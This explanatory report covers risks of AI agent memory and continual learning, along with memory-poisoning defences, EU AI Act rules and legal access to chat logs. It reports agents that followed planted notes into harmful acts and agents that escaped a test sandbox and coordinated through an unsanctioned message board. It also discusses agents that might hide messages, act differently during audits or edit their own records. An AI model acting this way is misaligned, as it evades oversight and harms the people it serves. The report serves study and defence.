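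When the first agent's prompt stated the bad goal, the second agent carried it out in 58% of runs. This fell to 18% when the prompt described only what the first agent cared about, such as its users depending on it to keep running. All 11 models carried out the bad goal in at least one scenario. The harmful act disappeared when the researchers removed the bad goal from the first agent's prompt. Notes could survive 100 sessions of unrelated work, and notes from weaker models also misled stronger ones.

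This is good evidence for Mallen's fourth premise, since the second agents were ordinary models with ordinary instructions. It gives some support to the third, because in the weaker version nobody told the agent to pass anything on. However, at least one of those prompts described an agent that keeps working notes because similar situations recur. The experiment does not test the second premise, because the researchers supplied the bad values themselves. They say current models do not generally pursue such goals.

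Das and colleagues also did not show a value spreading from agent to agent. Their second agent performed one harmful act, which it could have done without adopting the first agent's values or writing any further notes. Mallen's argument only works if agents that read such notes go on to write more of them.

The closest thing to a natural example happened in July 2026. Das and colleagues recount that OpenAI was testing agents' hacking skills when the agents escaped their closed environment and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Agents in separate test runs had used an internal store of software packages as a message board, where later agents read and built on earlier agents' notes. Nobody had designed the board as a memory. Because the agents were trying to solve their assigned tasks, the incident shows methods and short-term aims spreading between instances,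 but it is weaker evidence about lasting values.

### How far one note could travel

How many sessions a bad note can reach depends heavily on who shares the memory store. Suppose an agent handles five million sessions a day, and one in a million writes a note that would steer later sessions in an unwanted direction. We should then expect five such notes a day.

If each user has a separate store, a note can affect only that user's later sessions, perhaps three a day. If everyone shares one store and the software retrieves each note in 1% of sessions, each note reaches 50,000 sessions a day. The table shows the results if nobody removes any notes and the software retrieves each one independently.

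| | Separate stores | One shared store |
|---|---|---|
| New notes each day | 5 | 5 |
| Sessions that one note reaches each day | 3 | 50,000 |
| Notes after 30 days | 150 | 150 |
| Share of sessions that then read at least one | 0.009% | 78% |

More generally, let N be the number of sessions a day, p the chance that a session writes a steering note, and r the share of sessions that retrieve a given note. On each later day, one day's notes are read p·N × r·N = p·r·N² times, so doubling the number of sessions quadruples the readings. If each user has a separate store and runs u sessions a day, the figure is p·N·u, and doubling N only doubles it.

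These numbers are invented, and the 1% matters most. If the software inserts six entries into each session from a store of a million, the average entry reaches about 30 sessions a day. To reach 50,000, a note would have to look relevant to a very wide range of requests. But some agents load their whole memory file at the start of every session, which makes r 100%.

The calculation counts how often agents read the note, but an agent may ignore it, a summary may drop it, or a reviewer may find it. The calculation also leaves out copying, which could make the problem much worse. If one reading in 50,000 led an agent to write a new copy, and the software retrieved each copy as often as the original, the number of notes would double every day. In practice, growth would slow because the copies would compete for the same few places in the context window.

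The LessWrong sequence predicts that memory could be shared on this scale, but ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude attach personal memories to individual accounts. An intermediate case is a company whose staff all use one agent with a common memory store. A bad note could then reach the whole workforce but not the developer's other customers.

### Why a test goes out of date

By the same figures, a test could easily miss the problem. A team that ran 10,000 test sessions on this agent would have about a 1% chance of seeing at least one steering note. For a 95% chance, it would need about three million sessions, which is more than half a day of the agent's normal use.

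More test sessions would not give the agent the memory it will have in six months. Developers can test it with a memory store full of invented notes, but in a real store, each entry depends on earlier ones. An agent saves a lesson, acts on it, sees the result and saves another, and the notes that remain are the ones it kept finding useful. Mallen doubts that a tester can reproduce months of this selection before release, even with an artificial store of the right size.

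Oxford AIGI describes the problem from the perspective of a government institute that tests models. The institute tests a model and writes a report, which is useful because the public will get the same model. If the model keeps learning, users get later versions that the institute has never seen. Constant testing is not an easy solution, because a system that learns from its tests may learn how to pass them.

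Oxford AIGI applies this only to changes in weights and treats stored memory as a lesser problem, because text is easier to delete than behavior learned in the weights. But someone has to notice the fault before they can delete the text that causes it. The coding agent in Shao's experiment became far less likely to refuse harmful requests even though its weights hadn't changed, so the earlier test no longer reflected its behavior.

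*Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) treats both kinds of learning together. It models the system's output as a draw from p(· | z, x), where x is the current input and z is everything the system carries with it, including its memories and weights. Each session's input, output and feedback can change z. In a fixed system, z doesn't change after release, so a test done at release remains informative. In a learning system, two users who ask the same question may get answers from quite different distributions, because their copies of the system have had different experiences.

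One proposal is for evaluators to study a system's trajectory, the path it takes over time. They would build a sandbox, a closed test environment where many copies of the system go through long series of sessions. Some copies would receive inputs chosen by the evaluators, including hostile ones. Others would deal with simulated users who react to their behavior, or would choose their own next steps. At regular intervals, the evaluators would switch off learning and run a standard set of tests on each copy to see how its abilities and tendencies had changed.

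For the heating firm's assistant, this might mean simulating a year of invoices with customers who pay late, plead or lie. Every simulated month, the evaluators would pause the memory and check how the assistant wrote to a customer who had lost her job. If many copies became harsher, the developer would know before any real customer received a threat.

The sandbox records would also provide training data for a monitor that forecasts how a deployed system's behaviour would change, given its current state and likely inputs. An operator could then pause learning or restore an earlier state before harm occurred.

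Pacchiardi and colleagues describe two ways in which sandbox tests could fail to predict a system's behaviour. Small differences in early experience might grow into large differences in behaviour, as small errors do in weather forecasts, which would make long-range predictions useless. Or a system might have several stable patterns of behaviour, with the bad ones reachable only through rare sequences of events. Every copy in the sandbox could then settle into a good pattern while a few deployed copies settled into a bad one. A single example would show that either problem exists, but no number of good runs could rule it out.

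The paper is a proposal and reports no trial of the full method. In response to sceptics, it argues that researchers will only learn how serious these obstacles are by trying the method on memory systems already in use. It also argues that output filters are not enough, because a filter built for the original system may miss a new kind of harm or catch it too late.

### What the EU AI Act says about systems that keep learning

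European law has rules for systems that change after they go on sale. The EU's AI Act puts its strictest requirements on "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Before such a system goes on the market, its provider (usually the company that developed it) must complete a conformity assessment, a formal check that the system meets the Act's requirements.

According to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, a high-risk system needs a new assessment after any "substantial modification". Under paragraph 4, changes to a system that continues to learn do not count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation. The European Commission's *Recital 128* page describes learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". That wording seems broad enough to cover stored text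 as well as changed weights, though the provision does not mention memory.

According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, developers of high-risk systems that keep learning must eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. Suppose a recruitment assistant remembers which applicants managers chose to interview. If it ranks people with career gaps low, managers will interview fewer of them, and its memory will seem to confirm that such people are poor candidates. The developer would have to design the assistant to prevent such feedback loops as far as possible and deal with any that remained.

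These duties do not apply yet. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15* page, they start on 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. The law that postponed them, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), replaced paragraph 3 of Article 43 but did not change the learning exception in paragraph 4. It also requires the Commission to publish guidance by 2 September 2027 on how providers should plan their monitoring of systems already on the market. A recital of the Act, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, describes this monitoring as key to dealing with risks from systems that continue to learn.

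How much the exception allows depends on how precisely a provider must describe the changes. In *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, an analysis for the Centre on Regulation in Europe, Schnurr (2026) reads it as covering only changes within the limits of the original risk assessment. He also notes that providers can choose strategically how broadly to define that assessment. A provider could state that its recruitment assistant will learn each manager's preferred format for a shortlist, and test what happens when it does, but it could hardly list in advance every belief the assistant might form about applicants. If regulators accepted a vague statement that the system will adapt to its users, the exception would cover nearly any drift.

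General-purpose assistants fit the scheme even less well. Schnurr points out that they usually have no conformity assessment, so there is no approved starting point to measure changes against. If an assistant with tools gradually starts doing high-risk work that nobody assigned, the Act's rule about changed purposes does not make clear who is responsible. When Schnurr wrote in June 2026, the Commission was still preparing its guidelines on substantial modification. The heating firm's assistant would probably fall outside these rules, because chasing an unpaid invoice does not look like a high-risk use.

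### Limits, resets and steadier values

According to the LessWrong sequence, these risks are much more serious when updates are unreadable and unlimited, meaning that the system can drift any distance from the version its developer tested. If an agent learns only by writing text, people can search the text for worrying conclusions and delete them. The sequence therefore argues that companies are somewhat unlikely to release agents with unreadable, unlimited learning to the public, at least if readable memory is good enough for most jobs. Companies might still use such agents internally for hard research, and competition from open models could push them towards wider release.

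Readable memory helps only if reviewers recognise the significance of what they read. The heating assistant's note about court action is in plain English, but a reviewer searching for signs of rebellion would pass over it. Mallen also warns that an agent might hide a message inside harmless-looking text. Text is also easy to copy, so if an agent's learned character is stored in a few files, a person or another AI system could reproduce the agent elsewhere without access to the weights.

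Resets are better suited to bad goals that began in memory than to those that came from training, because the developer still has the original model and can restore it or use it to examine the saved notes. If training produced the bad goals, the developer may have no good version to return to. Mallen suggests deleting memory periodically, keeping separate memory stores and running some instances without memory. Deletion also removes useful lessons, and a reset does not undo what the agent has already done. A reset must also cover every place where the agent can write. When Das and colleagues removed the memory tool, agents saved their goals in ordinary files, and 11% of runs still ended in the harmful act.

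Developers can also try to make the model itself harder to sway. Character training aims to give a model stable values and a consistent manner. The LessWrong sequence is cautiously optimistic that this training will improve, and suggests that a model whose weights change during deployment could receive a little of it each day before resuming work. For text memory, the training would have to make an instance decline to follow a bad note when it reads one. The second agents in Das's experiment, which were released models with their normal safety training, often did follow such notes. That result is about models in 2026, and it gives developers a specific failure to train against.

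Continual learning could also help keep systems aligned. If an agent handles a new situation badly, its developer could make a lasting correction immediately instead of waiting for the next model. According to the sequence, however, an agent that is good at learning new tasks may not be equally good at learning better conduct. Readable memories would also give monitors more evidence than a single session's output. A commenter on the post suggested that an agent's choice of what to remember may be harder to fake than what it says.

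Memory might also help an honest agent explain its own actions better. If the bookkeeper asked in June why the assistant had threatened a customer with court in April, an assistant without memory could only guess from the letter it had sent. One that had kept its notes could show her the sentence in them about customers with money trouble, and she could delete it.

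## How can an operator keep an agent's memory under control?

The bookkeeper could delete the sentence about money trouble only after someone had noticed its effects, and by then the threatening letters had gone out. To catch such a note earlier, the heating firm, as operator, can check memories when the assistant saves them, when a later instance retrieves them and when they grow old. It can also keep logs and earlier copies to repair what the checks miss. Each of these measures has drawbacks, often because it blocks memories that the firm wanted.

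### Permission to write

A write rule stops outside text, such as the email with the false bank account, from becoming something the assistant treats as fact. In its 2026 guidance, Microsoft advises organisations that run agents to check that whoever is saving a memory has permission and that the user intended it to be saved. It also recommends keeping passwords, payment data and government identity numbers out of memory, and saving facts about health, race, religion or politics only if the user stated them explicitly.

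Interpreted strictly, the rule about intent would remove most of what ChatGPT remembers, because ChatGPT saves most entries without being asked. Interpreted more loosely, the rule would forbid unrequested memories only when they come from untrusted sources. Microsoft describes a check of this kind in its workplace assistant, Microsoft 365 Copilot. The check compares each explicit attempt to save a memory with what the user was asking for.

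Operators can also filter for suspicious content. *The Price of Safety* (Bhowmik, 2026) measured how such filters affect token use and accuracy when nobody is attacking. Tokens are the units of text by which companies charge for models. In each of three runs, an agent read 750 messages from LoCoMo, a standard set of long conversations with questions about them. A filter that looked for known phrases blocked nothing and used no extra tokens. A filter that asked a model to judge each message blocked the same three messages every time and added 1.5% to token use. Neither filter measurably reduced the agent's accuracy, though the experiment could have missed a loss of a point or two.

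These filters require few resources, but they can miss false statements. *Utility Under Attack* (2026) added false statements to a memory test, and a content filter blocked none of the 360. A filter that looks for hidden commands won't catch a false account number, because it contains no command and looks just like a real one.

*Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (Lam, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design called SSGM (Stability and Safety-Governed Memory), which places a layer of software between the agent and its memory store. The layer rejects any update that contradicts a set of protected facts. If the firm's real account number were among those facts, this check should keep the false one out of memory.

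The check would also reject the correct number if the firm really changed banks. Lam and colleagues acknowledge this problem, using the example of a user who moves house. The check wouldn't stop the note about court action either, because that note doesn't contradict any fact.

### A record of origin

When an operator can't tell from a memory's text whether it is true, its source may help. Microsoft advises operators to label every entry with its source, the identity behind it, the time and the model version. Operators have to attach the label when the agent writes the entry, because the agent's summary of an email, for example, can later look like its own knowledge.

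*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) presents a design that fixes an entry's origin when the entry is stored and lets it gain authority only through independent confirmation. In the developers' own tests on eight leading models, no attack succeeded against the design, while attacks on existing defences succeeded up to 68% of the time. Legitimate use did not suffer. Ding and colleagues point out that binding an entry to its origin only helps if the information about that origin is trustworthy. Keeping the original evidence as well takes more storage and adds delay, and no benchmark has yet measured these effects.

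An origin check also worked well in *Forget to Improve* (2026), a study of agents that run on small devices. It cut the success rate of planted entries from about 80% to zero. However, the check marked down entries that read like instructions, so the result is only weak evidence that it would stop a false statement of fact.

Operators then have to decide what to do with an entry from an untrusted source. Lowering its rank in searches can keep the agent from finding memories it needs. In one test in *Utility Under Attack*, the ranking left out every memory needed to answer 120 questions, and accuracy fell to about 4%. The heating firm would soon have the same problem, because Harlow's promise to pay also came from an outside email. The researchers suggest reserving places in the search results by source instead of lowering scores, but have not built this.

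### Separation by user and task

Separate memory stores prevent one person's information from reaching another person and limit how widely a bad note can spread. Microsoft recommends separating memory by user, agent and customer organisation, and giving each helper agent only the memory it needs. Access lists and credentials should enforce this separation, because a model may fail to follow an instruction to maintain it.

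The same boundaries also limit how widely agents can share useful lessons. If a company splits one shared store into ten, agents using the other nine may have to relearn what agents using the first have already learned. Microsoft lists the added complexity as another drawback.

Separating agents' official memory stores may not be enough to keep the agents isolated. In the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were meant to be isolated from one another communicated through an unsanctioned message board, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

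Any resource that one instance can write to and another can read can serve as memory. Mallen's post for Redwood Research includes shared code and Slack workspaces. At the heating firm, invoice comments, the shared calendar and the folder of draft emails would also count. The firm would need to list every such place and, for each one, either remove the assistant's write permission or apply the same checks it uses for the memory store. Removing write permission everywhere would make the assistant much less useful, since updating shared records is a large part of its job.

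### Checks at retrieval

A memory can be harmless when the agent saves it but misleading months later. Microsoft therefore advises operators to recheck each retrieved memory for relevance, freshness and malicious content before the agent uses it, and to prevent it from overriding safety rules. These checks add delay each time the agent uses its memory.

Bhowmik also tested a filter at this stage. For each question, the software retrieved ten memories and asked a model whether to trust or drop each one. The filter dropped only 2.2% of the memories, but 14.9% of questions lost at least one, because each question involved ten separate judgements. If the errors were independent, the share would be about 20% (1 − 0.978¹⁰).

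Almost all the drops were mistakes. In a sample of 50, reviewers found good reason for only two. Another 26 drops removed a memory relevant to the question, though only three of those made a right answer wrong. Overall accuracy did not measurably change, and token use rose by 3%. A chatbot can often do without one memory in ten, but an assistant that drops the memory of Harlow's promise might send a reminder a week too early.

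The filter received each memory without the question or the message it came from, which probably explains many of the errors. Bhowmik suggests supplying both, which would use more tokens, but has not tested this.

### Expiry

Expiry removes facts that were once true, such as Harlow's promise after the invoice is paid. SSGM gives each memory a weight that falls with time:

w(Δτ) = exp(−(Δτ/η)^κ)

Here Δτ is the time since the agent last retrieved the memory, η sets how fast the memory's weight fades, and κ sets the shape of the curve. With η at 30 days and κ at 1, the weight is 0.37 after 30 days and 0.14 after 60. If the operator sets the cut-off at 0.2, an unused memory expires after about 48 days.

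Each retrieval restarts a memory's expiry period, so a memory that the agent uses every week never expires. The note about court action could therefore outlast a customer's request not to be phoned at work, which the agent needs only once or twice a year.

Lam and colleagues report no experiments with SSGM. In *MemArchitect*, Kumar, Ba and Pan (2026) built and tested a prototype with a similar forgetting rule. The prototype estimates how retrievable a memory is as R = 1/(1 + (19/9)·t/S), where t is the time elapsed and S is the memory's stability, which grows with successful use. When the store becomes repetitive, the prototype deletes memories with R below 0.3 and merges those between 0.3 and 0.7 into general facts. It also keeps a score of how useful each memory has been and drops irrelevant memories at retrieval.

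Kumar and colleagues compared MemArchitect with MemOS, a system that keeps all its logs, using the small open model Llama-3.1-8B and questions from LoCoMo.

| Type of question | MemOS | MemArchitect |
|---|---|---|
| One fact | 74.0% | 53.2% |
| Several facts combined | 36.0% | 40.1% |
| Times and dates | 72.0% | 27.1% |
| Open domain | 45.0% | 56.3% |

The paper's headline gain of 7.45 points is the average of two comparisons. MemArchitect scored 12.6 points lower than MemOS. With a different model, Qwen-3B, it scored an average of 27.5 points higher than SimpleMem, which compresses memories.

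Kumar and colleagues attribute the poor score on dates to the forgetting rule, which deletes facts that come up only once, such as the day by which Harlow promised to pay. Yet they also credit the rule with a 39-point gain on dates over SimpleMem. Without a test that switches the rule on and off, it is hard to tell what the rule contributes. The experiment also measured only the accuracy of answers, so it doesn't show whether MemArchitect makes an agent safer.

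### Audit logs

Microsoft advises operators to log every time an agent creates, reads, changes or deletes a memory, along with the source, and to track where the memory spread. A log would not by itself stop the false account number from reaching customers, but the firm would need one to find the affected reminders and phone the customers who received them.

Detailed logs take up space and hold private information, sometimes including facts that a user has deleted from the memory itself. A log that nobody can alter gives investigators the most reliable evidence, but Ding and colleagues point out that an operator cannot erase data from it on request. SSGM includes such a log, so an operator in Europe would have to resolve that conflict before using it for personal data.

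### Return to an earlier state

Deleting one bad note may not be enough if the agent has already merged it into others. *ChronoMem* (Su, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) saves a snapshot of the whole memory after every write. A user can ask in ordinary language to return to an earlier version, and the software finds it and hides everything saved since. In tests on long conversations, agents using ChronoMem gave answers more consistent with the restored version than agents that relied on prompts or retrieval alone.

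The snapshots make restoration fast but take up storage. If each snapshot is a full copy taken after a write that adds one entry, 1,000 writes produce 1 + 2 + … + 1,000 = 500,500 stored entries. Saving only the changes would take less space but make restoration slower. Either way, the firm would lose all notes made after the chosen date, good and bad.

SSGM would instead keep the raw record of events and periodically correct the agent's summaries against it. In an example from Lam and colleagues, a user likes mildly spicy food, but after several rewrites the agent's summary records a love of very spicy food. If each update adds an error of at most ε, the total after 1,000 updates could reach 1,000ε. Correcting the summaries every 50 updates would limit it to about 50ε, plus whatever error the correction leaves. The proof assumes that the correction works, which is difficult to achieve in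 practice. The method also wouldn't protect against false information such as the bank email, because the raw record would contain it too.

Restoring only part of an agent can leave its behaviour changed. In *Layered Mutability*, Tallam (2026) changed an agent's written self-description to favour quick, decisive answers and let it save memories under that description. Tallam then restored the old description but kept the memories. A second model scored how decisive the agent's answers were on five business problems. The score was 2.0 at the start, 7.0 after the change and 5.4 after the restoration, so 68% of the shift remained. Five problems are too few for the exact figure to mean much, but an operator who checked only the self-description would have thought the agent was back to normal.

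None of these methods undoes what the agent did in other services, and restoration can add to the damage. According to Ding and colleagues, a restored agent may repeat a request in slightly different words, so that an outside service treats it as new and makes a second payment. To avoid this, the software has to keep a separate record of irreversible actions and reuse the recorded results. In their survey, Ding and colleagues found no work that reported how often recovery from corrupted memory succeeds or what resources it requires.

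The table compares the two designs with the controls Microsoft describes for its own product. "Tested" means the feature was part of the system in the LoCoMo experiment, which did not test each feature separately. Microsoft gives no figures for how well its controls work.

| Safeguard | SSGM | MemArchitect | Microsoft 365 Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission to write | Proposed | Planned | In use |
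| Record of origin | Proposed | Planned, for settling conflicts | In use, in audit records |
| Separation | Proposed | None described | In use |
| Retrieval checks | Proposed | Tested | In use |
| Expiry | Proposed | Tested | Follows the customer's retention rules |
| Audit log | Proposed | None described | In use for changes to memory |
| Return to earlier state | Proposed | None described | Advised for others, none described |

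Microsoft still describes a full trace, from the source text to the memory's effect on later conversations, as a goal.

### Memory that the agent cannot rewrite

DeChant (2025), in *Episodic memory in AI agents poses risks that should be studied*, proposes four principles for an agent's record of events it took part in:

1. People can interpret the memories.
2. Users can add or delete memories.
3. Users can detach the memories from the rest of the system.
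4. The agent cannot edit its memories.

Memories are easier to delete if they are stored outside the model's weights. But storing them separately may limit the agent's abilities, since human memories are spread across many parts of the brain and may be useful partly for that reason. An operator who controls the record can also withhold the agent's history from it. An agent with internet access can look up most other facts its operator withholds, but it can't find its own history online if the operator keeps that private.

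The fourth principle is that an agent should not be able to change the record of its past work. If its reward depends on what it reports about that work, changing the record may be easier than doing better work. DeChant acknowledges some tension between this principle and users' freedom to edit memories. The agent also has to produce the memory, so the rule can only apply once the memory has been written.

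Taken literally, the rule would forbid an agent from merging and updating its own notes, which many memory systems depend on. An operator could compromise by keeping the original records fixed and letting the agent write separate summaries. The heating assistant could still draw a bad lesson about court action, but the bookkeeper could check it against what customers had said and paid.

### Resets, repeated audits and an outside reviewer

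Mallen's countermeasures address the case where goals spread through memory after release. They include readable text, separate memory stores and periodic resets. If a bad note is equally likely to appear on any day, monthly resets would delete it after about 15 days on average. Someone could review the notes before each reset to save the useful lessons.

He also suggests repeating safety audits throughout deployment. These take staff time, and the audit team may already be busy with the next model. DeChant warns that an agent with memory could learn when audits happen or what they contain, and behave differently during them. Auditors could reduce this risk by testing a copy of the agent and discarding whatever the copy saves.

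An operator could use fewer resources by asking the agent itself whether its memory shows signs of a spreading goal. This may work early on, but an agent that has come to agree with the goal may not report it. Mallen suggests also looking for unusual patterns, such as a note that agents refer to far more often than other notes.

His last suggestion is that the operator use a second copy of the model to check the agent's actions, without letting it read the agent's memory store. Suppose the assistant threatens court action against a customer who has just lost her job. The reviewer hasn't read the note that such threats work, so it may well object.

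The reviewer's lack of information about the firm can also make it miss a bad action. If the assistant sends Harlow a polite reminder with the false account number, the letter looks ordinary to the reviewer. Giving the reviewer the assistant's memory wouldn't help, because that memory lists the false number as the new account. The reviewer needs information that the assistant cannot change, such as bank details that only the firm's owner can edit.

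A separate reviewer may also cost more to run, because it can't reuse the computation the agent has already done on the material. Mallen still thought in 2025 that such a reviewer, continuous audits and help from the AI itself could remove much of the risk without making the agent much less capable, but he offered no experiment to support this.

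## What power comes from access to many people's conversations, and who has it?

The heating firm's owner can read the assistant's notes about Harlow, but only the developer holds the notes and transcripts of every other firm that uses the same assistant. More than a billion people use OpenAI's models each week, according to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*. If each person had one conversation a week and a clerk took a minute to read it, reading one week's conversations would keep more than 8,000 clerks busy for a year. Software can sort them far faster, so power over this material depends on who may search it and what they may do with the results.

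### Five kinds of access

The most direct form of access is an employee or contractor reading a chat. In 2025, OpenAI let authorised staff and contractors do this to investigate abuse, give support, handle legal matters and, unless the user had opted out, improve its models. Anthropic's staff could not read chats by default, but could if the user consented or the company needed to enforce its usage policy. Google told Gemini users that it disconnected some chats from their accounts before human reviewers read them, and that it kept the reviewed copies for up to three years. Meta's terms for its AI products also allowed manual review.

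Automated safety scanning covers far more chats. All four companies use software to look for abuse, and a person may never see a chat that the software doesn't flag. OpenAI announced in August 2025 that when its systems detect a user planning to harm others, it sends the chat to human reviewers, who may report an imminent threat of serious physical harm to the police.

Companies can use statistical analysis to find patterns across many chats. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published studies in which software classified at least a million conversations and researchers saw only the totals. Google's and Meta's privacy policies also allow them to analyse how people use their products.

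Companies can also use chats for training or advertising. OpenAI trains by default on personal chats but not on business data. Since autumn 2025, Anthropic has asked consumer users whether it may train on their chats, which it keeps for up to five years if they agree. Google may train on chats that users let it save. It told users in 2025 that it did not use Gemini chats to show them ads. In early 2026, OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT, promising not to sell conversations to advertisers, and Anthropic announced that Claude would not carry ads.

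In EPIC's *Call for FTC Oversight, Investigation, and Suspension of Meta’s AI Chatbot Advertising* (2025), 36 advocacy groups objected to Meta's plan to use people's chats with its AI to personalise ads and content from 16 December 2025. They told the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, that users would have no way to opt out, and that Meta had announced this use two years after launching its AI features in September 2023. A company may still hold a user's chats when it changes its privacy policy, so someone who reads the policy before confiding in a chatbot can't be sure how those chats will be used later.

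Courts and police can compel a company to hand over chats. In the United States, police generally need a search warrant to get the content of stored messages. People who sue a company can get evidence through discovery, in which each side must give the other relevant documents. Governments can also seek analysis through contracts, and surveillance terms have become a point of dispute in military ones.

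### How Clio reports groups

Clio is Anthropic's system for studying how people use Claude without having staff read their chats. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Clio*. It works in five stages:

1. A model reads each chat and writes a short description of it, leaving out names and other identifying details.
2. Software turns the descriptions into embeddings and groups similar ones together.
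3. A model gives each group a title and a summary.
4. The software drops groups that contain too few users or chats.
5. A model checks the remaining summaries for private information, and staff see the ones that pass.

If the bookkeeper asked Claude how to word a reminder to Harlow, Clio might put her chat in a group called "Write payment reminders for small businesses". In a test on about 19,000 artificial chats whose topics the researchers knew, Clio reconstructed the mix of topics with 94% accuracy.

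Clio can also find misuse that is only visible across multiple chats. It found a network of automated accounts that were using similar prompts to produce spam for search engines, though each chat looked harmless by itself. Anthropic then removed the accounts, so someone must have been able to trace the group back to its members. Whether this kind of analysis protects individuals therefore depends partly on who can do that tracing, and for what reasons.

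A minimum group size also protects people less if someone can compare reports. Suppose the minimum is 50, and Monday's report shows 50 people in a small town asking about bankruptcy. On Tuesday it shows 51. Anyone who knows that Harlow opened an account on Tuesday can make a good guess about Harlow's finances. The company could prevent this by rounding the numbers or adding small random errors, which would make the reports slightly less accurate.

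Even if conversations are perfectly anonymized, the company can learn about groups. A report that a thousand workers at one port have been asking about strike law identifies none of them, but it would be very valuable to their employer.

### What the court ordered in *New York Times v. OpenAI*

The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023 for copying its articles without permission to build ChatGPT. Other news organisations and authors brought similar cases. They asked for ChatGPT users' conversations to find out how often it reproduced their work.

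On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted". The order covered chats that users had deleted. According to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025), it applied to the free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT and to most API users. It did not apply to ChatGPT Enterprise or Edu, or to customers with a zero data retention agreement, because OpenAI never stores those customers' prompts or the model's answers.

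The US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) ended OpenAI's duty to keep new data on 26 September 2025. OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already set aside, including chats that users had deleted, but it could erase those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. OpenAI also had to continue saving chats from accounts linked to several dozen listed websites, most of them news sites, wherever the users were.

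The news organisations also wanted to read chats. OpenAI says they first demanded 1.4 billion. They later asked for 120 million and then, according to National Law Review, accepted OpenAI's offer of a sample of 20 million, while reserving the right to ask for more. In October 2025, OpenAI proposed to search the sample and hand over only the chats that involved the plaintiffs' works. On 7 November, Wang ordered it to hand over all 20 million. In a letter quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Balks at Order to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025), OpenAI objected that it knew of no court that had ordered "wholesale production of personal information at this scale".

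OpenAI appealed, and lost on 5 January 2026. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs, Judge Affirms* (2026) reports that District Judge Sidney Stein found Wang had given enough weight to users' privacy. OpenAI (2025) notes in its appeal papers that Wang had also ordered it to give the same chats to the authors who were suing it.

The chats OpenAI had to keep came from a different period than those it had to hand over. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) gives the dates and exclusions for the sample.

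| | Kept under the preservation order | Handed over as a sample |
|---|---|---|
| Period | April to September 2025 | December 2022 to November 2024 |
| Customers left out | Enterprise, Edu, zero data retention; later also Europe | Enterprise, Edu, Business, API |
| Who can read them | A small OpenAI legal and security team | The news organisations and authors suing OpenAI |
| Safeguards | Separate storage, audited access, use only for legal duties | Personal details removed or masked, limits on copying and printing |

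In October 2025, OpenAI said it would not give the preserved chats to the Times or the court "at this time". The court had overridden users' decisions to delete those chats but had not shown them to anyone outside OpenAI.

Whether OpenAI fully obeyed the May 2025 order is disputed. In July 2026 the news organisations suing OpenAI asked the court for sanctions (News Plaintiffs, 2026). They allege that OpenAI kept deleting chats after the order and therefore had to replace more than a million chats in the sample. They also complain that the first version of the sample, delivered in December 2025, contained over 19 billion redactions, roughly a thousand per chat. Wang called that version unusable, and OpenAI supplied a less redacted one in January 2026.

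An OpenAI engineer told the court under oath that the company could not search a large set of chats for particular content. The news organisations' most serious allegation is that he later admitted it could. They also say that OpenAI already held 78 million chats with personal details removed. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that on 9 March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over 88 million more logs, from before the company introduced a filter against reproducing protected text.

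OpenAI called the allegations "blatantly false" in a statement quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI faces sanctions bid* (2026). In August it denied breaking the preservation order and asked the court to reject the sanctions request, according to Moreno's *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL* (2026). OpenAI's chronology of the case, which runs to the end of October 2026, lists no ruling on the request. At the start of November the parties were also waiting for a decision on whether the copying was legal, according to Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026).

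Anthropic has also faced such demands. OpenAI notes that both Wang and the Times relied on Anthropic's willingness to produce five million user conversations in another lawsuit.

Customers with zero data retention had the best protection because the service was built not to store their chats, which left nothing for the order to cover. When OpenAI only promised to delete chats within 30 days, a court could intervene before they were deleted.

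### Does a longer memory give power over people?

In *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human–AI Relationships*, Dorri and Zwick (2025) define memory power asymmetry as the imbalance of power that arises when one side of a relationship can record, keep, retrieve and combine the shared history much better than the other, and can use that history selectively. The side with the better memory is usually a company.

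The user and the company both took part in the conversation, but only the company can quote it two years later. A used-car dealer has a different advantage, which is knowing more about the car than the buyer does. When two friends argue, each has forgotten most of what the other once said, which makes it easier to forgive and to change. Dorri and Zwick think people lose this protection when they deal with a company that keeps a record of everything they say.

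They describe four ways in which the company could turn its memory into power:

- It can bring up the past episodes that suit it and leave out the others.
- It can become the authority on what happened. If a customer disputes a subscription charge, the company can cite an old chat that she no longer has.
- She may come to rely on the assistant to remember things for her, which makes it harder to leave.
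- Her disclosures add up, so that the company knows more of her weak points each year.

A user who believes that the assistant remembers everything may censor herself, even if the company does none of this. Dorri and Zwick expect this self-censorship to be strongest in long relationships that involve health, money or mental well-being, and weaker where people can see and delete what the system keeps.

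Their paper is conceptual, and they offer these claims as propositions for others to test. Some of the premises look too strong for current products. Chatbots forget and misremember. ChatGPT users can also search their old chats, so the customer with the disputed charge may have the same transcript as the company. But she can't see what the company learned by comparing her with millions of others, and the company decides how long her copy remains available.

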